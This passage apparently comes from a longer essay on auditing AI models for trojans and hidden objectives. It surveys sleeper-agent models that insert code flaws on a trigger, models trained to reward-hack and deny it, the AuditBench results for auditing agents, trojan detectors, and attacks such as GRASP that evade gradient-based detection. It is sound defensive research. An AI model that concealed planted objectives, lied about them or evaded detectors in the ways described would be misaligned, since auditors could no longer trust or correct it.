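A benchmark could measure this by planting the same trojan at lower and lower poisoning rates until each tool fails. An auditor would learn more from the poisoning rate at which a tool fails than from a single score on trojans that nearly always work.

### When failure counts against a tool

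Casper and colleagues also doubt that failing their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool. They used only twelve trojans and a multiple-choice survey, and other trojans or questions might have given different results.

Some of the failures are still strong evidence. Nearly everyone identified the smiley from the CPPN visualisation of the target output, so the question was answerable and the model contained enough information to reconstruct the trigger. The Fourier visualisation had the same objective, but people who saw it did little better than guessing. Anyone auditing a classifier with the Fourier version would need a good reason to expect it to do better on an unknown flaw.

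The style trojans are a weaker basis for criticism because the survey had no control to test whether people could recognise a style at all.

How much a failure counts against a tool also depends on the tool's purpose. An attribution method can't reconstruct a trigger that is missing from the image, but it might still help an engineer find which part of a misclassified picture caused the error. A failure counts most when the planted flaw is the kind the tool is meant to find, the experimenter has verified that the flaw works, and another tool or a control shows that a correct answer was possible.

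### One trigger or many situations

A trojan in a classifier links one feature to one output, so a synthesis tool can search for features that raise the logit of the target class, such as "bullfrog". A language model's secret preference for one country has no single output to search for, because it would appear in different words in answers about trade and about a border dispute. It may not have a single trigger either. The auditor has to decide which answers would count as evidence before searching, and each answer might look reasonable by itself.

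Yet a broad tendency can also be easier to notice. A few ordinary conversations may reveal that a model flatters every user, whereas ordinary photographs would reveal the smiley trojan only if one contained a smiley. The hardest objective to find would be one that affects many kinds of behaviour but only in circumstances an auditor is unlikely to create.

Some trojans in language models resemble a hidden objective more closely than trojans in classifiers do. Reese and colleagues describe earlier research on "sleeper agents", language models that write normal code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws if it gives 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from later tests. These models still have a definite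 trigger, but they respond to it by choosing a suitable flaw for each program instead of returning one fixed label.

### Language models with planted behaviours

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues ran a version of the auditing game in 2025. They planted a reward-hacking objective in a language model, a tendency to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers, and trained the model to conceal it. Three of four teams of human auditors, who did not know the objective in advance, found it. The result shows that people can sometimes find a planted objective that a model has been trained to conceal. Four teams and one objective are too few to estimate a success rate, and the same people can't repeat the exercise after learning the answer.

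In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a language-model agent and the single objective with 14 behaviours. These include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models to deny it in two ways, which produced four models per behaviour and 56 in total.

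The experimenters planted a behaviour by training the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the experimenters added a second stage of training. The milder version trained the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing. The harsher version also penalised the model's earlier answers that had revealed the behaviour.

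The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and set its instructions. The agent also receives one tool, except in the default condition. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it makes ten guesses, and a second language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The experimenters ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

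Three of the tools change how the agent gets text from the model. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own answer. Text completion has it continue a passage without any chat format. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, another language model writes varied inputs, and the agent receives all the results at once.

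| Extra tool | Needs the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier, as offering eight options did in the vision survey. An agent that listed ten common concerns without investigating would sometimes be right, so the improvement over the default agent is more informative than the success rate.

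How the experimenters trained the model mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents with the milder denial training. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations with the harsher denial training, and on those models no tool improved on the default agent by more than 2.1 points. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6 per cent on the easiest group, probably because those models had learned their behaviour from plain documents, the kind of text the tool makes them produce.

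Some of these behaviours are not hidden in the sense of the first premise. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appear in ordinary answers, and the default agent finds them reliably, although the model does not readily admit to them. Behaviours that appear only in certain situations are closer to trojans, and some of them are much harder to find by chatting with the model.

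Sheshadri and colleagues also note that their models may be easier to audit than a model whose objective developed gradually. They planted each behaviour with short, narrow training, which earlier research found leaves clear traces in a model's activations. The planted behaviour may also be tidier than anything training would produce by accident, as with the image classifiers whose reliance on an attribute follows a rule.

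### Tools that create inputs

The most successful tools in both fields help the auditor create new inputs. Synthesis tools construct pictures for an image classifier, and the scaffolded tools try many prompts on a language model and show what it writes.

Several of the AuditBench tools that read a model's internals lacked this advantage. The sparse autoencoders and two similar tools each examined activations from a set of 50 generic questions. If none of the questions brings out the behaviour, the activations may contain little sign of it, much as a saliency map can't mark a trigger that isn't in the picture. None of the tools that use internals helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies. The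 agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

Most of the successful tools for finding vision trojans used gradients or activations, whereas the three best tools in AuditBench needed only control over the text format. This is probably because a language model can write text resembling its training data, which may directly describe or illustrate the planted behaviour. A classifier returns only labels and scores, so a tool needs the classifier's internals or a very large number of trials to work out what a trigger looks like.

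Access to internals may still matter for audits. Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier tests in which auditors without such access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. None of their own 13 conditions compares the model with its version from before the planting. However, they cite evidence that an agent using this comparison could infer what the extra training was about much better than one relying on prompts. That agrees with the experience of the competition entrants who had a clean model.

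Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, a model sceptical of laws on AI. The default agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder's features, which concerned regulation and criticism of governments, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, and in 15 with text completion. The model was one of the 12 the experimenters had used to develop their tools, so the improvement might be smaller on a new model.

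Extra evidence can distract an auditor, as the combined images did in the vision survey. Agents that read the Petri summaries tested the model about a third as often as the default agent and spent much of that effort on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found some behaviours more often but did slightly worse overall.

Even accurate evidence may not be enough to find a hidden objective. For a model that writes code to pass specific tests without solving the problem, the sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Those features would count as a success if the tool were tested in isolation. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". It could also occur with vision tools, if a tool produced a clear image of a fork but the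 engineer didn't think to test the model on forks.

### Detecting a trojan without identifying its trigger

In AuditBench, the agent has to describe the planted behaviour. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, mostly tested only whether detectors could tell if a model contained a trojan. Research teams submitted the detectors, and the organisers ran them on trojaned and clean models that the teams had not seen.

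A detector can tell whether a model has a trojan without recovering the trigger correctly. TopoTrigger, one of the programme's tools for image models, first reconstructs many candidate triggers, favouring compact shapes over scattered ones. It then gives their shape, colour and effect on the model's labels to a separate classifier trained on candidates from other trojaned and clean models. The classifier can be right even if a person couldn't recognise any of the candidates. The method did significantly better than earlier published detectors on two sets of image models, but each additional ten points of accuracy required about ten times as many example models.

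Two other tools address problems that an auditor would face with the synthesis methods in the vision survey. An auditor can use K-Arm without knowing the target class. It devotes more computation to classes whose reconstructed trigger is small or shrinking quickly, which reduces scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two well-known earlier methods. Ex-Ray is designed to reject false alarms by comparing the neurons that a reconstructed trigger affects with those that distinguish the two classes in clean pictures. If they largely match, it treats the trigger as a natural difference between the classes. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one earlier detector by 17 to 41 per cent.

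Reconstructing a working trigger and recognising it are separate steps. Reese and colleagues report that triggers reconstructed by UNICORN, a tool for several kinds of trojan, produced the target label 95.6 per cent of the time on average. That shows the reconstructions affect the model, but not that a person could recognise them. The vision survey tested whether people could.

A reliable yes or no is enough for some decisions. A buyer who learns that a classifier probably contains a trojan can refuse it without knowing about the smiley. But detectors trained on example models may learn how those examples were made. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, although they still worked well when the architecture changed. To train a detector for a new kind of model, an auditor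 would need a large collection of similar models with and without hidden objectives, which would not be available.

Whether a model has a trojan can also be ambiguous. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball", although nobody poisoned its data. They also planted a trojan by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing any labels, so that a hat on another animal pushes the model towards "cat". They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a planted trigger from a natural feature. Someone investigating sabotage needs to know which it is, but an auditor worried about what the model will do should report both, because a tendency that arose by accident can still be harmful.

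### When a tool finds nothing

How much an auditor can conclude from a negative result depends mainly on how often the tool finds flaws of the relevant kind. Let p be the probability of a flaw before the test, d the probability that the tool reports it if it exists, and f the probability of a false alarm if it doesn't. If the tool reports nothing, the probability of a flaw becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

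Suppose the probability of a flaw before testing (p) and the false-positive rate (f) are both 10 per cent. If the detection rate (d) is 58 per cent, the overall success rate of the best AuditBench tool, a negative result lowers the probability of a flaw to about 5 per cent. If d is 22 per cent, the average on the hardest group of models, a negative result lowers it only to about 9 per cent. If d is 95 per cent, a negative result lowers it to 0.6 per cent, but the auditor would need evidence that the 95 per cent rate applies to the flaw in question.

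Running several tools helps less when they share a weakness, as they often do. If two tools each miss half of all flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. But all nine tools in the vision survey failed to reveal the style trojans reliably, so nine negative results would have been hardly more reassuring than one.

The calculation also assumes that nobody has adapted the flaw to the tool. A model's developer can make its visualisations misleading. Reese and colleagues describe an attack, GRASP, that changes how the model's output varies near the trigger, so detectors that search with gradients fail but the trojan still works. They add that detecting a trojan from a single model is theoretically very challenging, especially when the attacker uses cryptography to hide it. Success rates from tests in which nobody tried to evade the tool don't apply to such cases.

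If a tool finds nothing, an auditor can report that result, along with the share of planted flaws of a particular type that the tool found in tests and the conditions of those tests. If that share is high and the model resembles the ones tested, the result is good evidence against a flaw of that type. It doesn't show that the model has no hidden objective, or that the model is safe in situations the planted flaws didn't represent.

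Testers could make the claim more specific by planting flaws in copies of the model under audit and mixing these with the unmodified model, without telling the auditor which is which. The success rate would be measured on the same model, with the same tools and people, as the audit, but it would cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody had thought to plant.
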